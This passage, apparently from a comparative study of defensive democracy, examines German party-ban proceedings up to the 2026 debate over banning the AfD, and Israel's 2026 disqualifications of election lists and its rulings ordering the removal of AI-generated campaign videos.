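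The court's Second Senate, a panel of eight judges, hears these cases. It first invites the party to reply and decides whether the application is strong enough for a full hearing. Any decision against the party needs a two-thirds majority of six judges, so three can prevent a ban. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of the judges, normally by a two-thirds majority, for a single twelve-year term. A governing majority can therefore rarely fill the panel with its own supporters. Some of the judges will also have been appointed under a parliament elected long before the dispute, which partly addresses the circularity problem.

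If six judges find the party unconstitutional, they dissolve it and forbid any substitute organisation. They can also confiscate its assets for charitable purposes. Its members of parliament lose their seats, and anyone who carries on the party commits a crime. The judges may confine the finding to a self-contained part of the party, such as a state branch. The party cannot appeal within Germany, though it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. If the judges reject an application on its merits, a second application against the same party must rest on new facts.

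### The bans of the 1950s

In November 1951 the federal government applied to ban two parties. One was the Socialist Reich Party (SRP), which was two years old and full of former Nazis. One of its leaders, Otto Ernst Remer, was the officer who had helped to crush the plot against Hitler in July 1944. The party had won 11 percent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony that May. The judges banned it on 23 October 1952. They relied heavily on the way the leadership ran the party from above, and inferred that people who organised themselves on the leader principle would govern the state in the same way. They also took away the party's seats, although no statute then provided for this.

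The case against the Communist Party (KPD) took four years and nine months. The KPD had won 5.7 percent and fifteen seats in the first Bundestag election in 1949, but only 2.2 percent and no seats in 1953. The judges still banned it on 17 August 1956. They required an "actively combative, aggressive attitude" towards the constitutional order and found it in the party's commitment to revolution and the dictatorship of the proletariat. They added that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no foreseeable chance of achieving its aims.

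The SRP is the better example of a justified ban, because it was growing quickly only a few years after the end of Nazi rule, whereas voters had already removed the KPD from the Bundestag three years before the judges ruled. The KPD ban also did serious harm to individuals, since prosecutors brought criminal cases against thousands of people for continuing the party's work. The historian Josef Foschepoth has argued, from government files, that ministers and judges discussed the KPD case privately while it was pending. If he is right, the court was less independent of the government, which had applied for the ban, than it was supposed to be.

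### Two attempts against the NPD

The National Democratic Party (NPD), founded in 1964, soon won between 5.8 and 9.8 percent in seven state elections and had 61 members in state parliaments. No one applied to ban it. In 1969 it narrowly missed the five percent needed to enter the Bundestag, and it then won no seats in any state or federal parliament for 35 years. Opponents of party bans can reasonably cite this as a case where voters removed a party from parliaments without a court ban.

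The federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat all applied for a ban on the NPD in 2001, after a series of far-right attacks. It then emerged that the intelligence services had paid informants among the party's national and state leaders, by common estimates about one in seven of those leaders. The applications quoted some of these informants as evidence of the party's aims. On 18 March 2003 three of the seven judges taking part concluded that this made a fair trial impossible. The other four wanted to continue, but four votes were too few, and the case ended without a ruling on the party's aims.

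The Bundesrat applied again in December 2013, this time alone. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, explains that the case could go ahead because the court had received assurances that the informants were no longer active. The judges also laid down rules for future cases. During a case, the state must have no informants in the party's leadership. It may not base its application mainly on material that its own agents had a crucial part in writing, or use surveillance to learn how the party plans to defend itself.

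On 17 January 2017 the judges unanimously declined to ban the NPD. They found that it was working systematically to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", a programme that denies human dignity to everyone outside the community. However, they found that the party lacked potentiality because there were no "specific and weighty indications" that it might succeed. It had won 1.3 percent in the 2013 federal election and by 2017 had no seats in the Bundestag or any state parliament. It had about 5,000 members, compared with 28,000 in 1969, and 367 local council seats nationwide.

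Under the potentiality test, the state must show that a party's success is at least possible, but not that democracy is in immediate danger. The judges based the test on the word "seek" in Article 21, which they read as requiring action, so a party can be banned for fighting the constitution but never for its opinions. They also said that using force, or creating an "atmosphere of fear" in particular areas that keeps people out of politics, is a weighty indication that a party could succeed. Even a small party could be banned in such cases. The KPD judgment of 1956 had not required that success be possible, and the court expressly abandoned that part of it.

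The judges refused to add a separate test of proportionality, reasoning that Article 21 already contains all the conditions for a ban. The European Court of Human Rights does ask whether a ban is proportionate and meets a pressing social need. The German judges considered their standard fully compatible with the European one, but some legal scholars think it falls short of it.

### Withdrawing public money

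The NPD judgment left the state paying for a party that its highest court had just described as hostile to the constitution. Membership fees and donations made up only about 43 percent of the NPD's income in 2013, and public money covered much of the rest. The judges hinted that lawmakers could provide for milder sanctions, and within six months the Bundestag and the Bundesrat amended Article 21 by two-thirds majorities. The court can now exclude a party from state funding for six years, and the applicants can later ask for an extension. An excluded party and its donors also lose their tax advantages, but the party can still campaign and hold seats.

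Under the new paragraph, a party loses its state funding if its aims or its adherents' behaviour are "oriented" towards undermining or abolishing the free democratic basic order, whereas a ban requires that it "seek" to do so. A party's potential to succeed therefore does not matter when the court decides on funding. The Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government applied in July 2019 to exclude the NPD from funding. The party renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland") in 2023, and the court granted the application on 23 January 2024.

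The amendment was written as a general rule but aimed at one party, much like the Finnish and Baltic statutes that Loewenstein described. The delay also removed most of the amendment's effect. By 2024 the party already had too few voters to qualify for direct state funding, so the judgment mainly took away its tax advantages.

| Party | Application | Decision | Duration | Share of the vote | Outcome |
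|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRP | November 1951 | October 1952 | 11 months | 11% in Lower Saxony (1951) | Ban |
| KPD | November 1951 | August 1956 | 4 years 9 months | 2.2% nationally (1953) | Ban |
| NPD | January 2001 | March 2003 | 2 years 2 months | 0.4% nationally (2002) | Case halted over informants |
| NPD | December 2013 | January 2017 | 3 years 1 month | 1.3% nationally (2013) | No ban, for lack of potentiality |
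| Die Heimat (formerly NPD) | July 2019 | January 2024 | 4 years 6 months | 0.1% nationally (2021) | Loss of funding for six years |

A further application, made in 1993 against the Free German Workers' Party, failed because the judges decided the group was too loosely organised to be a party. The federal interior minister then banned it as an association.

### The timing trap

The potentiality requirement makes a party ban hard to time. The court cannot ban a party while it is too small to have a prospect of success. By the time the party is large enough to meet the requirement, a ban would remove the chosen representatives of millions of voters. In the previous section's decision model, the probability of a real threat (*p*) and the harm of a wrongful restriction (*A*) both rise as the party grows.

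German law creates only one side of the trap. Article 21 has no exception for popular parties, and since the judges have ruled out a separate proportionality test, it is hard to see how they could spare a party because many people vote for it. The Strasbourg court has not treated a party's size as a bar to banning it either. In 2003 it accepted Turkey's ban on the Welfare Party, Refah, which had won more than a fifth of the vote and led a government.

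Party bans also face a political obstacle, because elected politicians have to apply for them. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites a May 2026 survey in which 47 percent of respondents opposed a ban on the AfD (Alternative for Germany), 38 percent supported one and 15 percent were undecided.

Rijpkema proposes acting at an intermediate stage, once the danger from a party outweighs the harm of banning it. The SRP was probably at that stage, but a government may not recognise the stage while it lasts. The AfD won 4.7 percent in the federal election of 2013, 12.6 percent in 2017, about 10 percent in 2021 and 20.8 percent in 2025. In 2021, an observer could reasonably have expected the party to decline as the NPD did after 1969.

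A party's size also affects how much other parties could gain from banning it. In 2025 the AfD won 152 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag. If a ban emptied those seats, 478 would remain, and the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the Left, who won 269 between them, would move from a clear minority to a majority. These three parties are also pressing hardest for a ban. This does not show that they are acting in bad faith. They might never use this majority, because a judgment might well come after the next federal election, due in 2029, and the SPD currently governs with the Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU. But the potential advantage makes it essential that someone other than the applicants decides.

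### The dispute over the AfD

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, reclassified the AfD in May 2025 from a suspected to a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. It found that a disregard for human dignity marked the party as a whole. The AfD sued, and on 26 February 2026 the Cologne administrative court largely granted its request for interim relief. The hearing in the main case is due to begin on 10 March 2027, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung.

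The classification does not bind the Constitutional Court, which would examine the evidence for itself. The three applicants also don't have to wait for the Cologne court to rule. Many Christian Democrats still want to wait, and their argument has some force, since an application would look weak if another court had just rejected much of the same material. But waiting could take a long time, because the losing side in Cologne can appeal.

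Supporters of a ban spent the summer building their case outside the intelligence service. An extensive legal opinion published on 25 June 2026 rated the chances of an application as good, based on the AfD's basic programme, election manifestos, parliamentary motions and statements by its officials (Abendzeitung, *Gutachten*, 2026). Nichau (2026), in *unerwartet*, attributes the opinion to the GFF, a German civil-liberties organisation. Because the opinion drew on what the party itself had published, it largely avoided the problem that ended the first NPD case.

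In August at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter calling on politicians to start proceedings without delay, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). They accused the party of violating the principles of human dignity and democracy. The letter shows that this view is respectable among lawyers, but not that the six of eight judges needed for a ban would share it.

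At the end of August, Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the SPD defence minister, proposed a narrower case against what they called the AfD's *völkisch* part, the wing that defines the nation by descent. It would concentrate on the state branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. They did not expect a ban on the whole party, according to ntv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). The plan would respect the choice of most AfD voters, and the evidence is probably strongest in these branches. But the party is also most popular in these states, so the voters who lost their party would live mainly in the east. The judges would also have to decide whether a state branch is separate enough from the national party to be dissolved on its own.

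On 6 September the AfD won 43.8 percent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt. Two days later Hendrik Wüst, the CDU premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, called for a working group of federal and state governments, intelligence officials and constitutional lawyers to examine how to deal with the party. Correctiv reports that he wanted an open-ended review of every possible legal consequence and described a ban as the last way to protect the constitution. By 16 September seven CDU and SPD premiers were open to such a group, according to *Sieben Länderchefs wollen Bund-Länder-AG für AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026).

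The objections come mainly from the CDU and the CSU. Correctiv summarises several of them:

- Chancellor Friedrich Merz (CDU) said the hurdles for a ban were very high, though he would not rule out action against the *völkisch* part of the party.
- Boris Rhein (CDU), the premier of Hesse, pointed to the NPD cases and warned that proceedings could take years and still fail. He would rather make the AfD smaller by addressing its voters' concerns.
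- Markus Söder, the leader of the CSU, feared that a ban attempt would make the party a martyr.
- The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski argued that a ban could damage citizens' trust in the state, and that the issues behind the party's rise, such as migration, would remain.

Rhein's warning about time is well founded. An application filed in mid-2027 that took as long as the second NPD case would end in the summer of 2030. His warning about failure is less convincing, because that case failed on potentiality, which would hardly protect the AfD. The disputed question would be whether the party as a whole seeks to abolish the basic order, which the court decided against the NPD. Söder's fear is harder to assess, since no German court has considered banning a party of this size.

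Events in Saxony-Anhalt weakened any remaining doubt about potentiality. The AfD had 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament, three short of a majority. In October the CDU planned to leave the chamber during the vote for premier, but one of its members said he would stay, according to MiGAZIN's *Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). On 8 December the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund won the second round of a secret ballot with 44 votes, at least five of them from other parties, Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) reported. He became the first far-right politician to lead a German state since the Second World War. He still needs votes from other parties to pass any law, which for now limits the changes he can make to the state's institutions.

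On the same day, ten states asked for an open-ended review of the prospects for a ban, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesrat* (2026). Hamburg's SPD pressed for proceedings, while the city's CDU urged caution (Kleinschmidt, *CDU nennt Siegmund-Wahl «Schande»*, 2026). The federal and state interior ministers had ended their autumn conference four days earlier without agreeing on further steps. Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's leaders, expects an application in 2027, according to MOZ's *„Sie werden es probieren* (2026).

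Siegmund's election also gives the AfD some influence over whether an application to ban it is made. Saxony-Anhalt has four of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, one of the three bodies that could apply. Four votes cannot block an application, but each further state the party wins would make one less likely. This is a mild version of the deadlock that Loewenstein observed in 1930.

Other politicians have taken smaller precautions. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the Bundestag recently passed a reform that lets the federal intelligence service restrict its cooperation with a state if sharing information would seriously harm overriding security interests. The interior ministers have dropped their unanimity rule, so thirteen of the sixteen states can now take a decision. Both changes are general rules set in advance, and they took months at most. They limit the damage a hostile minister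 could do, and they don't remove anyone from office.

### What carries over to AI

The separation between applicant and judge would work almost unchanged for AI. An electoral commission that discovers a network of fake accounts could bring its evidence to a court, so that no single body both accuses and punishes. The rule that any of three bodies may apply is also worth copying, because a government that benefits from synthetic advertisements could not block a case by declining to apply. Since all three bodies depend on majorities, a law on AI could go further and also let a minority in parliament apply.

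Germany's rules of evidence for party bans would suit cases about AI in elections surprisingly well. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to attribute every act of a supporter to the party. It counts what ordinary members say or do only if it happens in a political context and the party has approved or condoned it. For adherents outside the party, it normally requires that the party influenced or approved the behaviour. Courts could treat a deepfake made by an enthusiastic volunteer in the same way, and punish the candidate only for material that the campaign commissioned or knowingly spread. The rule against evidence that informants helped to write would also apply to investigators who run undercover accounts, because the state would be relying on its own work if those accounts had produced much of a network's traffic.

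The potentiality requirement can also be adapted, with some care. It is usually impossible to prove that a deceptive campaign changed votes, and the German test does not require equivalent proof. A court could ask whether there are specific indications that the material might affect the result, such as its reach, its timing and the closeness of the contest. Clips seen by only a few hundred people would then fall below the threshold, as the NPD did.

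Germany's sanctions on parties range from observation through the loss of funding to a ban, and sanctions on AI could follow a similar scale. A regulator could begin by requiring labels, then limit paid distribution, and suspend a service only in the worst cases. But excluding Die Heimat from state funding took longer than the second attempt to ban it, so milder sanctions also need a simpler procedure if they are to be faster.

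The German model cannot be adopted as a whole, mainly because it is too slow. Even the SRP case lasted eleven months, while Slovakia's authorities had two days. The second NPD case took three years, during which a developer would have replaced an AI system several times, and the evidence would describe a product that nobody used any more. Requiring the agreement of six of eight judges makes sense for a decision that takes seats away from elected members, but it would make it impossible to remove a forged recording in time.

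A party is also unusually easy to put on trial. It has a name, leaders, a written programme, a bank account and lawyers, and in 2017 the judges could read its programme and question its chairman. The people behind an anonymous influence operation may be abroad and unknown. The ban on substitute organisations works because founding a new party takes members, money and public meetings, whereas someone who loses a network of fake accounts can set up another in an afternoon.

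## Israel: disqualified election lists and AI campaign videos

Israel decides within weeks whether to disqualify a list or candidate, while similar cases take years in Germany. In September 2026 the Central Elections Committee, which runs parliamentary elections, voted to bar two lists and two individual politicians from the 27 October election. The Supreme Court had dealt with all four cases by 2 October. Over the summer the committee's chairman, who is a judge, had also ordered government and opposition politicians to delete campaign videos made with AI.

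### The committee and Section 7A

Israelis elect the 120 members of the Knesset, their parliament, by voting for national lists of candidates. The Supreme Court's justices choose one of themselves to chair the Central Elections Committee. Its other members represent the parties in the outgoing Knesset, roughly in proportion to their seats. The Israel Democracy Institute (2026), a research organisation, told the Knesset in June that the full committee is a political body that may make biased decisions because the outgoing coalition usually has a majority on it. The institute considered the chairman neutral and wanted him alone to decide technical questions, such as whether a candidate is old enough or is an Israeli citizen. It left the committee's most far-reaching power, under Section 7A, for a separate discussion.

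Section 7A is part of Basic Law: The Knesset, one of the laws that serve Israel in place of a single written constitution. It allows the committee to bar a list or a candidate on three grounds:

- rejecting Israel's existence as a Jewish and democratic state;
- inciting racism;
- supporting armed struggle against Israel by an enemy state or a terrorist organisation.

An election list can be disqualified for statements as well as actions. The first ground can apply to different kinds of parties, because an Arab party might reject Israel's definition as a Jewish state, while a far-right Jewish party might reject its definition as a democratic one.

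A committee vote to disqualify a whole list stands unless the list wins an appeal in the Supreme Court. A vote to disqualify an individual candidate has no effect until the court approves it, so those cases go to the judges automatically, as The Jerusalem Post's *High Court hears appeals against disqualifications of Arab Knesset slates* explains. Individuals get stronger protection than lists, which is odd because barring a list takes a choice away from many more voters. In practice the difference matters little because barred lists appeal.

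Decisions to admit a list are much harder to challenge, because only the attorney general, the committee's chairman or a third of its members can appeal. The committee can consider a request to bar an individual only if a third of its members have signed it.

### How the court came to restrain the committee

The first important case arose in 1965, when the committee refused to admit the Socialist List because several of its candidates belonged to al-Ard, an Arab nationalist group that the defence minister had outlawed the year before. No statute then allowed the committee to reject a list for its political aims, but in *Yeredor* the Supreme Court upheld the refusal by two votes to one. Shimon Agranat, the court's president, treated the continued existence of the state as a constitutional fact that no public body could ignore. Yoel Sussman compared the state to a person, who need not consent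 to being killed, and drew on German ideas of a democracy that defends itself.

Haim Cohn dissented because he thought only a statute could take away a citizen's right to stand for election, however dangerous the citizen. Agranat and Sussman had in effect adopted Loewenstein's view that a democracy may depart from its own principles to survive. Cohn objected only to a ban without a rule set in advance, so he did not go as far as Kelsen.

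In 1984 the committee barred two lists. Kach, led by the rabbi Meir Kahane, wanted to expel Arabs from Israel, and the Progressive List for Peace, a joint Arab and Jewish list, supported a Palestinian state. The court let both run in *Neiman*, and Kahane won a seat. Most of the judges thought that *Yeredor* covered only lists that rejected the state's existence, so Kach's racism was not a ground for barring it. Justice Aharon Barak would also have required a reasonable possibility that a list could achieve its aims, which resembles the potentiality test that German judges adopted in 2017.

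In 1985 the Knesset passed the missing statute, Section 7A, whose first version barred lists that rejected Israel as the state of the Jewish people, rejected its democratic character or incited racism. In 1988 the committee barred Kach again, and this time the court unanimously upheld the ban. Polls had suggested that Kach would win several seats, and other right-wing parties stood to gain its voters. But the evidence against Kach was unusually strong, since Kahane had proposed laws against marriage between Jews and non-Jews, and it convinced judges who had no electoral stake in the ban.

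An amendment in 2002 made support for armed struggle a ground for disqualification and allowed the committee to bar individuals. Before the next election the committee barred the Arab politicians Azmi Bishara and Ahmad Tibi, along with Bishara's party, Balad. The court let all of them run. Barak, by then its president, set out strict tests. The forbidden aim must be central to what the list or candidate stands for, they must act to achieve it, and the evidence must be clear and convincing. The judges have never settled whether the aim must also have a prospect of success.

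The committee went on to bar Arab lists or candidates before the elections of 2009, 2013, 2015, April 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. The court reversed it every time, though in 2020 it admitted Heba Yazbak of Balad by only five votes to four. The court was stricter with the Jewish far right. For the April 2019 election, it barred Michael Ben-Ari of Otzma Yehudit ("Jewish Power"), a party founded by followers of Kahane, although the committee had admitted him. It barred two more candidates from the same circle later that year. Right-wing politicians cite this record as evidence that the court is biased.

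Later events support both the court's caution and its critics. Ra'am, an Islamist party, was on one of the lists that the committee barred in 2019, and two years later it became the first independent Arab party to join a governing coalition. Had the ban stood, it would have excluded a party that was moving towards the political centre. But Bishara left Israel in 2007 while police were investigating whether he had helped the Lebanese militia Hezbollah during the 2006 war, an accusation he denies. Otzma Yehudit has grown from a fringe group into a party of government, so the ban on Kach did not keep Kahane's followers out of power permanently.

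### The disqualifications of 2026

The membership of the committee that met in September 2026 reflected the results of the November 2022 election, when the parties behind Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu won 64 seats. The Jerusalem Post reports that the committee barred the Joint List, an alliance of mainly Arab parties, by 18 votes to 5 with one abstention. The committee also barred Ra'am, at the request of Netanyahu's Likud, Otzma Yehudit and the Choosing Life Forum. The two decisions would have removed all the Arab-led lists from the Knesset.

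The applicants accused Ra'am of having links to the southern branch of the Islamic Movement and to charities that had allegedly passed aid to bodies connected with Hamas. Ra'am replied that these links were indirect, that much of the evidence came from press reports, and that earlier attempts to bar it based on similar evidence had failed. It also pointed to its time in government and to its new candidate Yoav Segalovich, a former police major-general.

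Two members of the Joint List faced individual cases. The committee voted by 19 to 5, with two abstentions, to bar Ofer Cassif, a Jewish communist, for rejecting Israel as a Jewish and democratic state and supporting armed struggle against it. Cassif had supported international legal proceedings and sanctions against Israel, and argued that this was not support for violence. In February 2024, an attempt to expel him from the Knesset fell five votes short of the 90 required. Barring him from the next Knesset required only a simple majority in the committee and the court's approval.

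The case against Balad's chairman, Sami Abu Shehadeh, rested mainly on an article he wrote on 8 October 2023, while the Hamas attack on Israel was still going on. He said that the article did not endorse the attack and that he had written it before the attack's scale was known. The committee voted 31 to 4 against him, with its chairman, Justice Noam Sohlberg, in the majority.

Sohlberg's vote and the size of the majority suggest that many people outside the governing coalition also thought Abu Shehadeh should be barred. Only 24 people took part in the vote on the Joint List, compared with 35 in the vote on Abu Shehadeh, so at least eleven of those who voted on him did not vote on his list. The 18 votes that would have removed the whole alliance were barely half of the 35.

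Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara asked the court to approve Abu Shehadeh's exclusion because he had supported armed struggle, but she opposed excluding Cassif and Ra'am. The cabinet had voted to dismiss her in 2025, so she is very unlikely to have been acting for the government when she supported excluding Abu Shehadeh.

Nine Supreme Court justices, not including Sohlberg, heard the cases on 1 October and ruled the next day. The Jerusalem Post's *Supreme Court allows Cassif, Ra'am, Joint List to run* reports that they unanimously restored both lists, because the evidence did not meet the strict standard for excluding a whole list, and admitted Cassif by seven votes to two. All nine condemned his statements, but the majority held that the evidence fell short of the required "critical mass". David Mintz and Alex Stein dissented, holding that his conduct amounted to support for armed struggle.

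Abu Shehadeh withdrew before the judges ruled on him. They had called his remarks "painful, outrageous and nauseating" and indicated that they would uphold his exclusion. He called withdrawing the most difficult decision of his political career, according to AlTaher (2026), in *Israeli Supreme Court overrules decision to disqualify Arab lists from election*. Many Arab activists thought he should have insisted on a reasoned judgment. They had a good point, because the court would have upheld the exclusion of an Arab politician or list for the first time since *Yeredor*, and without a judgment future candidates do not know which of his words were decisive.

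The committee was more lenient with Otzma Yehudit, a member of the governing coalition. On 24 September it voted 19 to 10, with one abstention, against barring the party. The Democrats, a left-wing party, and the Zulat Institute, a research organisation, had accused Otzma Yehudit of inciting racism and denying Israel's democratic character. Baharav-Miara found the evidence deeply troubling and thought the party had come very close to the threshold for disqualification, but she did not think it had crossed it.

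The Democrats went to court and lost on 4 October. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court of Justice rejects bid to bar Otzma Yehudit* reports that the judges dismissed the case on procedural grounds and did not examine the accusations. The Democrats had no right to appeal, and they had not asked the attorney general, who had that right, to do so. The ten committee members who had voted to bar the party could not appeal either, because that took a third of the committee, about twelve members. The Democrats also wanted to bar Itamar Ben-Gvir, the party's leader and the national security minister, and Tally Gotliv, a member of the Knesset. They had not collected the required signatures, and they had waited more than two weeks before challenging Sohlberg's refusal to consider the request.

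These procedural rules sensibly give priority to protecting parties from exclusion, but they make review by the Supreme Court uneven. The court can always review the case of a list that the committee's majority dislikes, but it can review the case of a list the majority favours only if the attorney general, the chairman or a sizeable minority objects. The judges therefore corrected the committee's votes against the Arab lists but never decided whether its vote for Otzma Yehudit was right.

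Seats were also at stake. In 2022 Ra'am and the alliance of Hadash and Ta'al, two parties from the old Joint List, won five seats each. If both lists had been missing from the ballot and their voters had stayed at home, the other parties would have shared those ten seats in proportion to their size, and Netanyahu's bloc would have risen from 64 seats to about 70 without gaining a vote. The committee's majority may have sincerely believed its accusations, but it had an interest in accepting them.

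### The chairman's orders on campaign material

Under Section 17b of the Elections (Propaganda Methods) Law of 1959, the chairman decides complaints about campaign videos without party representatives. He alone can order a campaign to stop breaking that law. Parties can ask the Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, to review his decisions.

The law is much older than AI, so chairmen have had to interpret it broadly. In 2021 the party Yesh Atid petitioned over a fake video in which its leader, Yair Lapid, appeared to give an election speech. Justice Uzi Vogelman, who heard the petition, asked why anyone would believe anything if everything could be faked. Sohlberg quoted this in 2026, when former prime minister Naftali Bennett complained about a doctored image published by Likud. It showed Bennett and Lapid in a scene that falsely suggested a deal with Arab parties.

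*Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, by the Israeli law firm S. Horowitz, analyzes Sohlberg's ruling in that case. Nobody had proved that Likud used AI, but Sohlberg found that this made no difference. Section 13 of the 1959 law forbids campaigning that unfairly interferes with another party's campaign, and a fake that looks authentic does so whatever software produced it. He ordered Likud to remove the image and added that a clear and visible notice might well have prevented the deception.

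But Sohlberg refused to order Likud to publish the correction Bennett wanted, because Bennett had waited a week before petitioning and Sohlberg feared that a correction would only revive the story. He also declined to order labels on AI content in general, because he thought the legislature should first have a chance to regulate it. This was Cohn's position in *Yeredor*, applied to a much smaller restriction.

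The Knesset took up the task in the summer. Earlier in the year, Eitan Ginzburg, a member of the committee from the National Unity party, had written to Sohlberg to press for safeguards, as ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling* reported. The Israel Democracy Institute supported a duty to label AI content but considered the draft too broad and vague to enforce. It wanted the duty to cover material that could mislead voters about its origin, but not ordinary editing. It also advised lawmakers to be very careful about changing election law shortly before a vote, and preferably to do so with broad agreement. It accepted this bill because the changes did not harm equality between parties and would help the election run properly. The Knesset passed the election law in mid-July, according to Israel National News' *Knesset approves Elections Law for the 26th Knesset* (2026).

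The new Section 2A2 of the 1959 law requires the labels and leaves their form to the chairman. Sohlberg's rules apply to material first published on or after 26 July. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*, they cover content that shows a person, place, event, document or object in a way that could make viewers take it for a genuine record. Other uses of AI need no label, which is close to what the institute had recommended.

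*Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains that a campaign may label its material with a written notice or one of two symbols, one for material made mostly by digital means and one for material altered by them. On video, the notice must stay visible throughout, in letters at least 5 percent of the screen's height or width, whichever is greater. In audio, a voice must read it out at the beginning and end. The law presumes that anyone who follows these instructions has met the duty to disclose, but they must still follow other rules, including the ban on unfair interference.

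On the day the rules took effect, Sohlberg ordered finance minister Bezalel Smotrich and the Religious Zionism party, which he leads, to delete a poorly labelled AI video from all their accounts. The video, which Smotrich had posted on Facebook, showed Gadi Eisenkot, an opposition leader and former head of the army, shaking hands with the Palestinian president Mahmoud Abbas. Mansour Abbas, the leader of Ra'am, then joined them. Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026) reports that a caption said the video had been edited with AI.

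He found that the video could mislead voters, and so broke the ban on unfair interference, because it realistically showed an event that had never happened and implied a political connection between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas that did not exist. The caption did not prevent this, because its wording and the way Facebook displays posts meant users would not always notice it. This is consistent with the Bennett ruling, where he had a clear and visible notice in mind.

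The invented handshake is the safer of the two reasons, because whether it took place is a question of fact and nobody disputed the answer, while campaigns often argue about how close one politician is to another. Smotrich relied on this in his reply, which Arutz Sheva's *אירוע שלא התרחש* (2026) ("An event that did not happen") quotes. He said that the truth would remain after he removed the video, because reality was not AI, and that Eisenkot's government would establish a Palestinian state. He was free to say so in a speech. The ruling would have been stronger if Sohlberg had relied on the handshake alone, since a judge who decides which political alliances are real comes close to having the authority over facts that Kelsen distrusted.

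### The order against Eisenkot

Eleven days later, Eisenkot's side lost a case that Likud had brought against a video he posted on 10 July. In the video, which lasted two and a quarter minutes, he walked through mostly AI-generated scenes, including soldiers in combat, a military ceremony and two soldiers at the door of a house, apparently bringing news of a death. The written decision of Sohlberg (2026), dated 6 August, does not discuss deception, because no one claimed that viewers would take the scenes for real.

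Sohlberg decided the case under Section 2A of the 1959 law, which forbids campaigns to use a public body's assets, including intangible ones. He held that the army's uniform is such an asset. If Eisenkot had used real footage of soldiers, or actors in uniform, the violation would have been obvious. Generating the soldiers with AI made no difference because it served the same purpose.

Eisenkot's party reasonably objected that Section 2A is supposed to stop officeholders from exploiting their access to public resources, and that the video gave him no unfair advantage because anyone can generate images of soldiers with AI. Sohlberg answered that equality between candidates is only one of the section's three purposes. He said it is also meant to keep public assets for the public as a whole and to protect trust in an apolitical public service, and that repeated images of soldiers behind a candidate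 undermined both purposes.

The party also pointed out that the law has a special rule for the army, Section 2B(b), which forbids campaigns to create the impression that the army supports a party. That rule applies only in the 90 days before an election, and the video appeared earlier. Sohlberg replied that the two sections overlap but neither replaces the other. A party that filmed in an army base might use the army's assets without suggesting that the army supported it, and a party might suggest support without using any assets. This reading is reasonable, but it gives the 90-day limit less effect than the Knesset probably intended, since most campaign images of soldiers include uniforms.

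Sohlberg worried that the rules on campaigning might restrict the content of political debate. The army matters a great deal in Israeli politics, and military service was a major issue in this election. But he decided that Eisenkot had plenty of other ways to make his points, and that the Knesset had already chosen to limit the use of the army in campaigns. He left open whether a brief or marginal appearance of soldiers would also break the law. He ordered Eisenkot to remove the video and pay Likud 5,000 shekels in costs.

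The party had complained that Likud's own Facebook page showed a photograph of its leader with soldiers. Sohlberg refused to consider this as a defence because another party's violation requires a separate petition. He noted that he already had a petition about the photograph pending.

### Comparing the two powers

Sohlberg's orders went against Likud, Smotrich and Eisenkot. On 1 October, while his colleagues were hearing the disqualification cases, he also ruled in Smotrich's favour over a video in which guards dragged away Supreme Court judges and the attorney general. Baruch (2026), in *Judge clears Smotrich’s explosive campaign video targeting judges*, quotes him as saying that the video was hard for him to watch. But he held that politicians may use images of senior officials to criticise them, and left voters to judge the video. This ruling is the most persuasive evidence of his independence,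 because it protected an attack on his own court.

Four rulings are a small sample, and a judge who only wanted to look balanced might have produced a similar pattern. But each order relied on a general provision that Sohlberg would have to apply to the next party too, and gave reasons that lawyers could check. Committee members have no comparable duty to treat like cases alike when they vote on lists. In 2026 the majority rejected the request to bar Otzma Yehudit, which had itself just asked the committee to bar Ra'am.

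The court's habit of reversing the committee may even encourage such votes. Walla's *המשחק הפוליטי בדרך לבג"ץ* ("The political game on the way to the High Court") describes the committee as a political battleground where everyone waits for the judges. A party can please its supporters by voting to ban an Arab list without having to live with the result. The votes still do harm, because Arab citizens see every few years that most of the committee would rather not have their parties in parliament. The fakes carried the same message. Likud's doctored image of Bennett and Lapid, like Smotrich's video, attacked rivals by placing them alongside Arab politicians. Another AI-generated Likud video showed Eisenkot embracing Mansour Abbas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel must enforce its new election rules*.

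The stakes were also higher for lists than for videos, because a list that misses an election has to wait years for the next one. A campaign that loses a video can make another, and Likud quickly issued a new version of the Eisenkot video after critics said that one of its figures resembled Eisenkot's son, who was killed in Gaza. It is easier to trust a single judge with decisions about videos, and the chairman would compare less favorably with the committee if he alone could ban parties.

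Separating the applicant from the judge, as Germany does, would remove most of the committee's partisanship. The committee could vote only on whether to ask the Supreme Court for a ban, and a list would stay on the ballot until the judges agreed. Israel already does this for individual candidates. Extending the rule to lists would change little in practice, but it would stop the parties from banning their rivals themselves.

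Sohlberg's orders were less effective against the danger of paralysis. Eisenkot's video had been online for 27 days when Sohlberg ruled. Likud took 11 of those days to petition, and Sohlberg, who had declined to issue an interim order, took the other 16. The Jerusalem Post argued in its editorial that a ruling is meaningless if it comes weeks after a fake has reached hundreds of thousands of voters. An award of 5,000 shekels will not deter a national campaign, and the newspaper warned that parties may decide a violation is worth it if the worst consequence is deleting the post.

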